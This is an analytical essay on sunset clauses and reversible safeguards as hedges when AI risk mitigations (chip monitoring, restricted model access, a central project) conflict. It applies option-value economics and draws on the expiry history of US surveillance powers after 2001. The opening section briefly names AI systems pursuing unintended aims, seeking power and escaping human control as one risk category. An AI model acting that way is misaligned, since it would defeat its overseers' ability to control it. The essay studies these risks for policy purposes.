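# Sunset clauses and reversible safeguards as hedges when AI risk mitigations conflict

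## What sunset clauses and reversible safeguards are, and the conflict they answer

A sunset clause ends a law or a power on a stated date unless someone acts to renew it. Legislatures have attached such clauses to emergency powers, tax cuts and regulatory agencies. Reversible safeguards are a broader category that includes any protective measure adopted with a plan for undoing it, whether a statute, a company's rule about who may use a product, or a government laboratory. Both have drawn interest as hedges in the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) because some measures that reduce one AI danger increase another, and nobody can yet say with much confidence which danger is greater.

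### Three risks that pull against each other

Misalignment means an AI system pursuing aims its developers and users did not intend, possibly to the point of escaping human control. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways humans could lose control: people hand decisions to AI systems to keep up with competitors, or developers accidentally build agents that seek power. Misuse means an AI system doing what its user wants when the user wants to cause serious harm, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons. Power concentration means a few people, firms or governments gaining so much control over others that no one can check it, for example because AI makes mass surveillance cheap or because automation leaves most people dependent on whoever owns the machines. Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we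 fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) sorts the worst outcomes into the same three categories and notes that they overlap.

A mitigation is a measure meant to reduce one of these risks, but mitigations have side effects on the other two. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes of a "genuine tension between the different dangers". He gives the example of bioterrorism, where AI could help terrorists kill millions, but an overreaction could lead to a surveillance state.

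**Monitoring of computing power.** Training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of specialized chips. Governments can count these chips because they are physical objects made by a handful of firms, unlike code and data, which anyone can copy. The lightest kind of monitoring is a reporting duty. The 2023 US executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, required developers to report any system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Heavier kinds would build the monitoring into the hardware, with chips that report their location, attest to how much computation a training run used, or stop working without a license. The Chip Security Act, one of the milder versions, is before the US Congress and would make companies verify that advanced chips stay where the law allows. Its supporters stress in *The Chip Security Act* that the text rules out any reading that would require a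 kill switch. A July 2026 news report that Senator Banks's office reposted, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), described the bill as heading into the Senate's annual defense legislation.

Monitoring of this kind lowers the risk of misuse, because fewer chips reach hostile actors. It could also lower the risk of misalignment, if states used the readings to check that nobody trains beyond an agreed limit. But it raises the risk of power concentration, because the readings show who is computing what, and licensing lets the issuer decide who may compute at all. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes how officials could use the same hardware to watch legitimate research, suppress commercial competitors, or deny computing power for political reasons. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that incumbent AI firms could capture the regulator.

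How people weigh monitoring against its risks to privacy and security depends partly on how large a disaster they expect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concedes that monitoring may infringe privacy, or create security risks where it reaches military data centers, but still treats the danger from AI as the overwhelming consideration in most cases. Dean Ball, whose *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) looks at monitoring inside the United States, calls on-chip governance a government-mandated security vulnerability at the least and a surveillance backdoor at worst. He also doubts that it would work, since capable models already run on consumer machines and a mandate could push users into an underground market. This doubt matters as much as his security objection, because a person who expects monitoring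 to miss most of the danger has little reason to accept any surveillance in exchange.

**Restricted access to a powerful model.** In spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are software flaws unknown to the software's makers. *Radical Optionality*, by the legal scholars Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock (2026), notes that a developer could probably have released a similarly capable model to everyone without warning and broken no law, though the release might have done significant harm. Serving only vetted users removes much of that risk. Governments have begun to restrict access too. OpenAI staggered a model release in June 2026 after a request from the Trump administration, according to press reports cited in *The Law of Stop* (2026), and released its latest ChatGPT model in July after a delay over White House cybersecurity concerns.

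Limiting access to approved users reduces misuse, but it gives the people who keep the list power over everyone who is not on it. Andy Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, but objects that a handful of private companies would decide who works at the frontier and which lines of research are permissible. They would hold this power even if they behaved well. Restriction may also slow work on misalignment, because outside researchers cannot find faults in a model they cannot examine. Amodei, who works at one of those companies, worries in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies". Parth Asawa and Joseph Gonzalez, in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, observe that people who want the same things (innovation, democratic accountability,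 no catastrophe) reach very different conclusions on this question. The two reject the choice between a few dominant laboratories and powerful open models without adequate safety oversight.

**A central project** is a single national or international body that develops, licenses or holds the most capable AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, expects the US government to bar private companies from the most advanced work and spend trillions of dollars on a "Manhattan Project" for AI, perhaps from 2027 or 2028. *Should there be just one western AGI project* sets out the main safety argument for such a body: developers who race have less time for safety research and find it harder to pause at the crucial moment, and merging the Western projects would end the race among them. Thieves would also have fewer places to steal from. A merger could therefore reduce both misalignment and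 misuse, although the same essay finds it unclear whether it would speed up or slow down the race between the United States and China.

A central project increases power concentration because no rival in the West would hold a comparable system. But racing between projects also raises the risk of a coup, because it leaves less time for precautions against coups. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants the opposite of a central project, with many developers building technologies that favor defense. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) makes a case for concentration, while describing intuitions as divergent and careful analysis as scarce. The disagreement depends largely on whether one sees a second project as a check on the first or as another competitor in the race.

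Past security measures give some reason for caution in all three cases. *All Watched Over* (2026), a Windows on Theory post by an AI safety researcher, recalls that there were many real Soviet spies in the McCarthy period, and that the US National Security Agency (NSA) faced real terrorist organizations when Edward Snowden worked there. It concludes that, in hindsight, the loss of freedom was still not worth it. People can make that judgment only after a measure is in place, which is the argument for setting a mandatory review date in advance.

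### The parts of a temporary measure

If a legislature orders developers of frontier models to report every large training run to a new office for three years, the three-year limit is a sunset clause. In *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, distinguishes two kinds. An unqualified sunset ends the law automatically, which suits a law built around one emergency. The other kind lets legislators extend the law after a test period.

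Extending a measure past its expiry date requires a renewal rule, which sets who must agree, by what majority and on what evidence. The rule should also specify whether a renewed law gets a new expiry date or becomes permanent. A review trigger is a date, event or measured threshold that requires a named body to reconsider the measure, possibly well before it expires. In the example, a leak of the developers' reports might be such a trigger.

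A transition clause keeps orders already issued in force after the law that authorized them expires. If the new office opened an inquiry in the last week of the third year, such a clause would let the inquiry continue, perhaps for years. The US Congress included such a clause in its temporary surveillance powers of 2001.

Rollback is the set of steps that undo a measure in practice, such as deleting data, restoring access, closing offices and returning assets. Ending the law does not complete these steps. When a reporting duty lapses, for example, the reports already collected can remain on a government server. AI rules seldom plan for rollback. After what *The Law of Stop* calls the Mythos episode of June 2026, access to the Anthropic model was restored in a set sequence, with each stage conditional on evidence. According to the paper, current provisions for stopping AI almost entirely neglect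 this kind of structured reopening.

International agreements have a similar gap. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Lennart Finke (2026) separates a relaxation condition, which loosens a limit such as a cap on training computation, from a termination condition, which ends the agreement for good. He looked for termination conditions in existing treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, naval forces, the climate and the ozone layer. None of them has criteria for ending the whole treaty. They mostly cover what happens when one state wants to leave early.

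If nobody acts, a law with a sunset clause expires, while a law that is only subject to review stays in force. Reviews can still lead to changes, but their record is uneven. Frazier reports that from 2001 to 2006 nine US federal agencies analyzed more than 1,300 regulations and changed very few, while a later study of hundreds of reviews at 22 agencies found that they revised, clarified or eliminated text 90 percent of the time. The 90 percent figure probably overstates how much reviews change, because it counts a clarified sentence the same as an abolished rule. Frazier treats review as the least a legislature should do when it cannot get a sunset clause.

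A sunset date also does not guarantee that a law will end. Frazier warns that legislators may win over opponents by promising an honest review later, only for the politics to shift, the evaluation to leave out something important, and the temporary law to become permanent. Institutional inertia, the tendency of established measures to continue whether or not the reasons for them still hold, affects renewals as well as permanent laws. The main doubt about sunset clauses and reversible safeguards is whether a promise to reverse a measure can survive this inertia.

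### From Colorado to AI law

Colorado passed the first modern American sunset law in 1976 to rein in bureaucracy. The law set termination dates for state regulatory agencies, and each agency would close unless the legislature reviewed its performance and voted to keep it. About three dozen states had adopted the idea by the early 1980s. Several later repealed or suspended their laws after finding that the reviews took a great deal of legislative time and rarely closed a sizable agency.

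Legal scholars began studying the subject seriously somewhat later. In *Temporary Legislation* (2007), Jacob Gersen described laws with built-in end dates as an old and underrated form of lawmaking that affects who holds power within a legislature and how much lawmakers know when they decide. He argued that temporary laws should be the default for newly recognized risks, because a legislature that must decide again later can use what it has learned in the meantime.

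Proposals for AI sunset clauses often come from people who fear overregulation. Frazier worries that outdated rules will stay in force and slow progress. His example is the requirement that truck drivers set out warning triangles behind a parked truck, which makes little sense when the truck has no driver. He would pair sunset clauses with "sunrise" clauses, under which a law takes effect only after the regulator has shown that it can enforce the law. A sunset clause would also serve a civil libertarian who wants an end date on chip monitoring because the power might outlast its justification. It would be less useful to someone whose greatest fear is a biological attack, who may see the expiry date as the day protection stops.

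### Radical optionality

Winter directs the Institute for Law & AI, a research organization where Bullock is a senior research fellow. Their essay of April 2026 offers another way to keep choices open, which they call radical optionality. It rests on four assumptions:

- There is a real possibility of transformative AI, meaning AI that brings a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, within ten years.
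- Its capabilities, benefits and risks are profoundly uncertain.
- A technology with such military and civilian uses will inevitably need some government oversight.
- Building the capacity for that oversight takes years, so waiting for the technology to arrive means starting too late.

Winter and Bullock conclude from these that governments should avoid restrictive rules for now and build up the ability to regulate as fast as they can, at almost any cost in public money. They want reporting and transparency duties, whistleblower protection, government testing of models, better security at AI laboratories, and reforms that let agencies hire technical experts. They estimate that the abandoned US reporting rule would have required about five companies to each send roughly one email every few months. For later restrictive rules, they suggest if-then commitments, which take effect only if a specified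 condition occurs.

Under radical optionality, a government keeps its options open by not yet binding anyone, but the danger may arrive before the rules do. Adopting a temporary safeguard gives it protection from the first day, with the risk that it can't remove the measure later. Winter and Bullock think removal is hard because regulatory regimes are "stickier and more path-dependent" than people expect.

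Their main evidence is that Congress passes few laws (27 bills became law in 2023), so a broad statute is unlikely to be reversed once enacted. That argument applies fully only to permanent laws, because a law with an expiry date ends if a gridlocked Congress does nothing. But the date can be too distant to help, since AI changes so fast that five years is close to permanent. In June 2025 Congress considered a ban on enforcing state AI laws, which would have lasted ten years in one version and five in the last, before the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Winter and Bullock count this temporary measure as a loss of options, because the states would have been unable to act for years while no federal law replaced theirs.

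The other objection is that the time for preparation has run out. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that measures to keep options open had seemed to be all that was possible, but that they "are not enough" now that the risks have arrived. He wants mandatory outside testing and a government power to block the release of dangerous models. His outline limits that power to four risks (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the others) and calls for protection against political favoritism, but sets no end date for the power. Comparing such a power with a temporary version, or with none, requires a separate calculation.

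The powers a government uses to regulate can also be abused. Winter and Bullock are "basically convinced" that the danger of governments using AI to entrench themselves should limit what authorities governments receive. They therefore left off their list of proposals an expansion of the Defense Production Act, the law that lets a US president direct private industry. Their example is the dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic, in which the government seemed to them to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish a company for its position in a contract negotiation. They add that one might want the executive to have these same powers in a real emergency.

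They propose legislative and White House oversight of the agencies, and a rule that officials may use only AI systems that reliably refuse illegal orders. White House oversight is a weak remedy when the abuse comes from the executive branch, as it did in their own example. They also argue that many kinds of capacity add little to a government's power over its citizens. That is persuasive for a team that tests models for dangerous abilities, but less so for a register of who trains what, which would be a natural first step toward licensing. In a shorter restatement in July, Bullock (2026) wrote that he could not promise that nobody would abuse the new authorities. The essay does not propose expiry dates for those authorities.

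## Weighing a temporary measure against a permanent one and against none

Radical optionality is a proposal for governments to keep their options open, but it does not estimate the value of an open option. Economists have a method for estimating that value, first developed for decisions about land. The method also shows when a temporary safeguard is better than a permanent one and when it is worse than none.

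### What an open choice is worth

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area or preserve it. Development is irreversible, but a preserved area can still be developed later. The benefits of preserving are uncertain, but people will learn more about them with time. They showed that a decision-maker who ignores the chance of learning more will undervalue preservation, and they called the missing amount quasi-option value. Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, also developed the idea. Many later writers shorten the term to option value, meaning the extra value a choice has because people can still change it once they know more.

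The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, gives an example with a forest and two periods. At the start, nobody knows whether the forest holds something valuable, such as useful genetic material. Preserving it in both periods yields 320 if it does and 60 if it doesn't. Preserving it for one period and then clearing it for farming yields 140 either way. If the two possibilities are equally likely, a binding promise to preserve the forest forever is worth 190 on average. An owner who preserves it for the first period, finds out what it holds and then chooses gets either 320 or 140, which averages 230. Being able to act on the information is therefore worth 40.

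Option value is the average value of the best choice in each case, minus the value of the choice that is best on average. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows that this difference is never negative. It is zero if waiting brings no news or if no possible news would change the choice.

Irreversible actions can still be right. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stress that developing at once can be right if the immediate benefit is large enough. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the preference for flexibility holds more widely than economists had recognized, but it fails when people are very unwilling to shift benefits from one period to another.

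The forest example assumes that information arrives while the owner waits, which Fisher and Hanemann call independent learning. Sometimes only acting produces the information, as when an oil company has to drill exploratory wells to find out what lies offshore. This dependent learning strengthens the case for some early action. AI safeguards involve both kinds. The danger from frontier models will become clearer over time whether or not a government monitors chips, but only actual monitoring will show whether officials would leak the readings or use them against a company they dislike. So uncertainty about the danger is a reason to wait, provided waiting is safe, while uncertainty about the officials is a reason to run a trial. A small trial may be enough, since Fisher and Hanemann make the policy conclusion depend on how much development it takes to get the information.

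### Collingridge's dilemma, for technologies and for safeguards

In 1980, David Collingridge, a scholar of technology and society, described a problem of timing. Early in a technology's life, people can control it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. He adds, in a passage quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks* traces the loss of control to the groups that form around a technology and have an interest in its continuation.

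Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, see the same problem in AI. They write that by the time anyone properly understands a system's abilities and effects, it may be too late to intervene. They compare this with a pandemic, where lockdowns and border closures work best before the disease has spread, when the evidence for them is weakest. They advise acting early and adjusting the rules as information comes in.

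That advice assumes the adjusting will happen, but the dilemma applies to the safeguard as well as to the technology. When a government opens an office to license large training runs, nobody knows whether the office will abuse its position, and closing it would be easy. Five years later its record is clear, but closing it is harder because it has staff and contractors, and some licensed firms benefit when their rivals are refused. Before those interests form, the government can set an expiry date that schedules a decision on whether to keep the office.

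Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are cheap to correct. He called the cost of correcting a mistaken decision its control cost. Where nobody knows that cost in advance, he advised choosing options with low fixed costs, so that a mistake wastes less. He also listed features that make a technology hard to reverse: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialized infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, the US space shuttle and large irrigation schemes, among other cases. A central AI project would have all these features, which makes it a poor candidate for a trial. The abandoned US reporting rule had almost none of them, since it needed little more than a few emails.

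### An illustrative model

A simple model makes the comparison concrete. Its numbers are invented, and they serve only to show what the answer depends on.

A legislature is considering a safeguard, and a trial will reveal whether it is good or harmful. The safeguard is good with probability q and harmful with probability 1−q. Keeping it has value G if it is good and −L if it is harmful, and having no measure has value zero.

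A permanent measure stays in force either way, so its value is:

qG − (1−q)L

A temporary measure should stay if it is good and end if it is harmful. Politics may get both decisions wrong. The survival probability, s, is the chance that a harmful measure stays in force after its expiry date. The early-lapse probability, e, is the chance that a good measure ends anyway. The value of the temporary measure is:

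q(1−e)G − (1−q)sL

Any gain or loss during the trial is the same whether the measure is temporary or permanent, so it matters only when comparing either one with no measure.

Suppose the measure is equally likely to be good or harmful (q = 0.5), with a value of 10 if it is good and −30 if it is harmful.

| Choice | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent measure | 5 − 15 | −10 |
| Temporary, perfect sunset (s = 0, e = 0) | 5 − 0 | +5 |
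| Temporary, s = 0.8, e = 0.1 | 4.5 − 12 | −7.5 |
| Temporary, s = 0.3, e = 0.1 | 4.5 − 4.5 | 0 |
| No measure | | 0 |

The +5 in the second row is option value in Fisher's sense. With perfect knowledge, the legislature gets 10 half the time and 0 the other half, an average of 5. Its best choice without that knowledge would be to adopt nothing, which yields 0.

If harmful measures survive eight times in ten, most of that value disappears. The temporary measure is still 2.5 better than the permanent one, but it is 7.5 worse than doing nothing. A legislator should therefore vote for the expiry date if one of the two measures is certain to pass, but defeat the whole proposal if that is still possible. With e at 0.1, the temporary measure beats doing nothing only if fewer than three in ten harmful measures survive. The hedge therefore depends on whether harmful measures end, and the main evidence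 on that is the history of temporary security powers since 2001.

Some evidence from ordinary regulation supports this. Jones and Quandt (2025), in *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, a think-tank study of US states, found that sunset laws work best when the threat of expiry is credible and renewal is an active choice. Otherwise, they write, the dates become symbolic.

A temporary measure can also lose to a permanent one. If q rises to 0.9 and everything else stays the same, the permanent measure is worth 6 and the temporary one 5.7, because the safeguard is so likely to be good that the risk of losing it early outweighs the chance of removing a bad one. The temporary measure is better than the permanent one only when (1−q)(1−s)L is greater than qeG. Someone who mainly fears a biological attack will set G high and so lean towards a permanent measure. Useful safeguards have lapsed in practice.

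A drafter can influence s and e, but usually not separately. Requiring a two-thirds vote to renew makes a harmful measure less likely to survive, but also makes a good one more likely to lapse. In the original example, each percentage point of s lowers expected value by 0.15 and each point of e lowers it by 0.05, so accepting up to three extra points of e would be worthwhile to remove one point of s. If G and L were swapped, the ratio would reverse.

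The model also overstates the value of the sunset clause because it treats s as unrelated to how harmful the measure turns out to be. For power concentration the two are probably linked, since a measure that entrenches the people who run it is more likely to survive its expiry date. Suppose harmful measures come in two equally common types. One does 10 units of harm and survives 20 percent of the time. The other does 50 and always survives. The average harm is still 30 and the average survival probability is 0.6. With e at 0.1, the temporary measure has a value of −4.5 when calculated from those averages, but −8.5 when the two types are calculated separately.

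### Damage that an expiry date cannot undo

Some harm continues after the measure that caused it ends, unlike the harm considered so far. Chip readings a government collects can leak in the second month of a three-year trial, and ending the program will not undo the leak. Officials who control a central project might use it to escape oversight before the first review, and would then control the review as well. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the trial causes lasting damage of 60. The expected loss is 6, which is more than the gain of 5 from even a perfect sunset. The permanent version carries the same risk, so a temporary measure is still better than a permanent one, but the best choice is now to adopt nothing. A legislature that goes ahead anyway needs protections that work from the first day, such as strict limits on who may see the data.

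Waiting can do permanent damage too. The OECD chapter makes this point about climate policy, where governments can't recover the money spent on cutting emissions or reverse the warming that happens while they wait. The release of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, is a close parallel in AI. Anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer, and once the weights are published, no government can collect all the copies, so a restriction on release that comes too late may have little effect.

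Releasing model weights is therefore like clearing the forest, and restricting them is like preserving it. Officials can lift a restriction afterward but cannot impose one on a model that people have already downloaded, which is a reason to restrict first and review later. Early lapse is also more harmful than the model implies. If a restriction expires for a month before Congress renews it, the models released in that month stay released. The argument may run the other way for a central project. Merging several competing laboratories into one could destroy a balance of power that nobody knows how to rebuild, so the safeguard might be the irreversible step. The advice to keep options open does not settle either case until someone has worked out which choice is harder to undo.

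*The Value of Waiting in Lawmaking* treats a law as an investment whose costs the legislature cannot recover if the law fails. Fagan and Khan list the conditions under which that model favors delay: the spending on lawmaking is unrecoverable, the legal environment is becoming more certain, the rule's value is growing over time, and its immediate benefits are small. AI does not fit this list well. The value of a rule on frontier models may well be growing, but it is hard to argue that the environment is becoming more certain, and the immediate benefits are not small, given what Claude Mythos Preview could already do. Someone who thinks the serious dangers are still ten years away will see the immediate benefits as smaller and have a better case for waiting.

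### A trial that teaches nothing

The model assumes that a trial reveals whether the measure is good, but for rare disasters it often won't. For example, a monitoring scheme might cut the chance of a catastrophic attack from 2 percent a year to 1 percent if it works, and leave it at 2 percent if it doesn't. The chance of five years without an attack is then about 95 percent if the scheme works and 90 percent if it doesn't. After five such years, a legislator who began at even odds should be only about 51 percent confident that the scheme works. Supporters will credit the scheme for the absence of attacks, opponents will say there was never much danger, and the trial will have given neither side much reason to change its mind.

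In the model, if a trial provides no information, good and harmful measures survive with the same probability, k. The value of the temporary measure is then k times that of the permanent one, which comes to −5 with the original numbers and k at 0.5. For any k, the result falls between permanence and doing nothing, so it can never be better than both. The expiry date still limits the damage from a bad bet, but it no longer has option value.

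Tax law scholars have debated this objection. Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, argues that sunset clauses do not tend to give lawmakers the better information or greater flexibility that their supporters claim. Fagan and Faure (2012), in *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars in the Normative Evaluation*, find her argument compelling for tax but too broadly applied. For AI safeguards, much depends on what the trial measures. The absence of a catastrophe provides very little information. Smaller and more frequent events can provide more, such as inspectors finding smuggled chips, company data leaking, or a restriction shutting out legitimate researchers. Even these measurements become outdated quickly, since a three-year trial ends with evidence about models that are by then three years old.

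### Easier to pass

A sunset clause can also affect whether a measure becomes law. The usual explanation is that opponents give way because they expect a second chance to defeat it. *Sunsets Are for Suckers* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) describes Gersen's version, in which a temporary law spreads the cost of enactment over time and people discount the later part.

A sunset clause can also make a law look cheaper. Underhill and Ayres give the example of the 2017 US tax cuts. Because Congress set many of them to expire, their projected cost over ten years was $1.5 trillion instead of $2.2 trillion. A watchdog group called the expiry dates a way of hiding the true cost, because it expected a later Congress to extend the cuts.

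*Sunsets and federal lawmaking* (Fagan and Bilgel, 2015) provides the main estimate of how a time limit affects a bill's chance of becoming law, based on bills in the US Congress of 2007 to 2009. According to Underhill and Ayres, the sample was 1,025 randomly chosen bills, and about 31 percent had a time limit. Of those, 13 percent became law, compared with 5 percent of the permanent bills.

That gap could mislead, because sponsors may add a sunset precisely when they expect trouble. To address this, Fagan and Bilgel used the number of children a legislator has, which supposedly affects the choice to include a sunset but doesn't otherwise affect the bill's chances. They estimate that a sunset raises the chance of passage by sixty percent on average, and by about twenty percent for the bills that actually included one. These appear to be proportional increases, since only 13 percent of the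 bills with sunsets passed, too few for a rise of twenty percentage points. The method is somewhat suspect because legislators with more children may also be older and more senior, and seniority could help a bill regardless of its expiry date.

Underhill and Ayres tested whether sunset clauses change individuals' support for a law. They recruited 1,639 US adults online and randomly assigned each to read a liberal, conservative or neutral proposal on Medicaid (public health insurance for people with low incomes) or drug overdoses. The proposal had, also at random, no sunset, a five-year sunset, or a five-year sunset that applied unless the health department certified that the law had worked. Neither sunset raised support overall. Both raised support for the conservative laws, mostly because liberals opposed them less, but neither reduced conservatives' opposition to the liberal laws.

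The authors call this a "sucker" effect. They warn that the survey was too small for firm conclusions about subgroups, and that legislators may not behave like online volunteers. Medicaid is also very different from chip monitoring. A finding that matters more for AI is that readers who saw either kind of sunset thought Congress less likely to keep the law if it proved ineffective. In the model's terms, they assumed that an expiry date lowers s.

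If that assumption is wrong, easier passage does harm. With the earlier numbers and s at 0.8, a sunset improves the outcome by 2.5 when it replaces a permanent law that would have passed anyway, and worsens it by 7.5 when it lets a law pass that would otherwise have failed. Suppose a hundred such laws would have passed as permanent ones. If sunsets raise passage by twenty percent, twenty more laws pass, for a net gain of 100 (250 from the improved laws, less 150 from the extra ones). If they raise it by sixty percent, sixty more pass, for a net loss of 200. The break-even point is an increase of one third, and the two estimates from Congress fall on opposite sides of it.

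If s were below 0.3, the same extra laws would be worth having. A drafter who offers an expiry date to win over opponents of a monitoring power is therefore making a claim about s, and the opponents should ask for evidence of it before they agree to vote for the power.

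## What happened to temporary security powers in the United States after 2001

The United States after the attacks of September 11, 2001, is a first source of evidence about s. Within seven weeks, President George W. Bush had proclaimed a national emergency, Congress had authorized military force, and a surveillance law, the USA PATRIOT Act, had taken effect. Of these measures, only the PATRIOT Act had end dates that Congress itself would have to extend, and they covered only some of its powers. In 2008, Congress added another surveillance power, Section 702, also with an end date.

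This history does not give a value for s, because people still disagree about which powers were harmful. The nearest thing to a test case is the bulk collection of Americans' telephone records, which official reviewers examined closely and found had achieved very little.

### The PATRIOT Act from 2001 to 2011

The USA PATRIOT Act passed the House by 357 to 66 and the Senate by 98 to 1. The administration had wanted permanent powers, but House negotiators insisted on an end date. The compromise set sixteen provisions to expire on December 31, 2005.

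Most of the sixteen provisions loosened either the criminal wiretap laws or the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). That 1978 law makes the government go to a special court before it wiretaps suspected spies and terrorists inside the country. Congress passed it after learning that officials had spied on Americans for their political views, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). One of the sixteen provisions let investigators share wiretap evidence with intelligence agencies, and another let internet companies hand over messages in an emergency without a court order.

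Other powers in the act had no end date. One expanded the FBI's authority to demand phone, bank and credit records by letter, without a judge's approval. The Justice Department's inspector general later reported that these requests rose from about 8,500 in 2000 to more than 39,000 in 2003. Members of Congress who voted for the act because parts of it would expire had no scheduled second vote on this power.

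In December 2005 a renewal bill stalled in the Senate, where 52 members voted to end debate, eight short of the 60 needed. The same day, the *New York Times* reported that the NSA was wiretapping international calls without court orders. Two short extensions kept the sixteen provisions in force until March 2006, when Congress made fourteen of them permanent, with the Senate voting 89 to 10.

The two exceptions were among the most criticized provisions. Section 206 allowed roving wiretaps, which follow a target from one phone to the next. Section 215 let the FBI get a secret court order for business records and other "tangible things" relevant to a terrorism or espionage investigation. Congress set a new end date of December 31, 2009 for both, and for the "lone wolf" power, a 2004 provision that allowed surveillance of a foreign terrorism suspect with no known ties to any group.

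The fact that Congress made fourteen of the sixteen provisions permanent is not strong evidence that expiry dates do nothing. Several of the fourteen were technical updates that few people opposed, so the figure may mostly reflect useful measures rightly staying in force. The renewal also added protections, including a right for companies to challenge Section 215 orders in court. Its greater drawback was that it set no later date by which Congress had to review the fourteen again.

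Congress extended the other three powers four times in eighteen months. It put one extension in a defense spending act in December 2009 and another, in February 2010, in a bill that had started as a change to Medicare payments for doctors. In February 2011 the House voted 277 to 148 to extend the powers until December, short of the two-thirds needed under a fast-track procedure, and passed the bill six days later under ordinary rules. The Senate cut the extension to three months. The fourth extension passed on May 26, 2011, by 72 to 23 in the Senate and 250 to 153 in the House, hours before the deadline. President Obama was in France, so a machine that copies his signature signed it. It extended the powers until June 1, 2015.

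### The telephone records program and the lapses of 2015 and 2020

During those four extensions, almost nobody outside the government knew what the NSA was doing with Section 215. After September 11, the agency had begun collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk on the president's authority alone. The records showed which number called which, when, and for how long, but not what anyone said. In May 2006, two months after Congress renewed Section 215, the surveillance court approved the collection under that section. It accepted that the records as a whole were relevant to terrorism investigations because some of them would prove to be. The court renewed its orders about every ninety days.

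In 2011 the administration supplied a classified description of the program for members of Congress to read before the vote, but the House Intelligence Committee did not share it with the rest of the House. Many representatives therefore extended the power without knowing its largest use. A sunset clause relies on legislators having better information when they decide again, and most of them did not have it here.

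Edward Snowden's disclosures made the program public in June 2013. That December, a panel of five experts appointed by Obama concluded that the records had not been essential to preventing attacks and that investigators could have obtained them in time with ordinary court orders. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, then reviewed the cases the government had cited as successes. It reported in January 2014 that it could not identify one threat to the United States where the program had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation.

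The board found one case in seven years in which the program had arguably helped identify an unknown suspect. He was a San Diego taxi driver who had sent about $8,500 to a Somali militant group, and the board thought the FBI might well have found him anyway. Three of the five members also concluded that Section 215 did not authorize the program. The other two disagreed and thought past successes were too narrow a measure of its value.

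A program that reviewers judged ineffective had passed four expiry dates in secret, but once it was public, the next date mattered a good deal. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 215 did not allow the program, and the House voted 338 to 88 for the USA FREEDOM Act, which would end it. Senate leaders wanted to extend the powers unchanged but could not get the votes. The three powers expired on June 1. On June 2 the Senate passed the House bill 67 to 32, and Obama signed it that day. The opening statement in *Oversight of the Foreign Intelligence*, the record of a 2019 House hearing, credits the act with ending a program that rested on a "highly strained interpretation" of the 2001 law.

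The new act gave the NSA 180 days to move away from bulk collection, and on June 29 a surveillance court judge let the agency resume it for the time that remained. Collection stopped in late November 2015. The NSA kept the old records for longer, partly because people suing over the program needed them as evidence.

Under the replacement system, phone companies held the records and the NSA requested those connected to a suspect's number. In 2018 the agency deleted everything it had received under this system since 2015, because companies had sent records it had no right to hold. By early 2019 it had stopped using the system, before its legal authority expired. The Oversight Board later put the cost at about $100 million. The system produced fifteen intelligence reports, only two of which gave the FBI information it did not already have. The administration nevertheless asked Congress in August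 2019 to make the legal authority permanent.

A stopgap spending law moved the end date for all three powers from December 2019 to March 15, 2020. The House passed a longer renewal on March 11, by 278 to 136, but the powers lapsed before the Senate passed a different version in May, by 80 to 16. President Trump then threatened a veto, House leaders pulled the bill, and the two chambers never agreed on a text. Congress has not restored the powers.

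Section 215 went back to an older, narrower form covering businesses such as hotels, car rental firms and storage companies. A transition clause keeps the expired versions available for investigations that began before the lapse, some of which can run for years. The lone wolf power was probably the easiest to lose, since the Justice Department had told Congress it had never used the power. Roving wiretaps and the broad form of Section 215 expired a little over fourteen years after the date Congress had first set.

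### Section 702 and its expiry dates

Section 702 grew out of the warrantless wiretapping program that the *New York Times* had revealed. The Bush administration then took the program to the surveillance court, which approved it in broad terms in January 2007. When the government sought renewal in May, the court insisted on deciding for itself whether there was probable cause against each target. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration complained of an "intelligence gap", and in August Congress passed the Protect America Act, which was to last 180 days. The law expired in February 2008 after a fifteen-day extension, and Congress replaced it with Section 702 in July.

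Section 702 lets the government collect the calls, emails and messages of foreigners abroad from American phone and internet companies without a separate court order for each person. It had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). When a target writes to an American, the message goes into the database too, and the FBI can search the database for that American without a warrant. A 2022 court opinion counted more than 278,000 improper searches, according to Locke Step's opinion newsletter *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*. They included searches for 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign.

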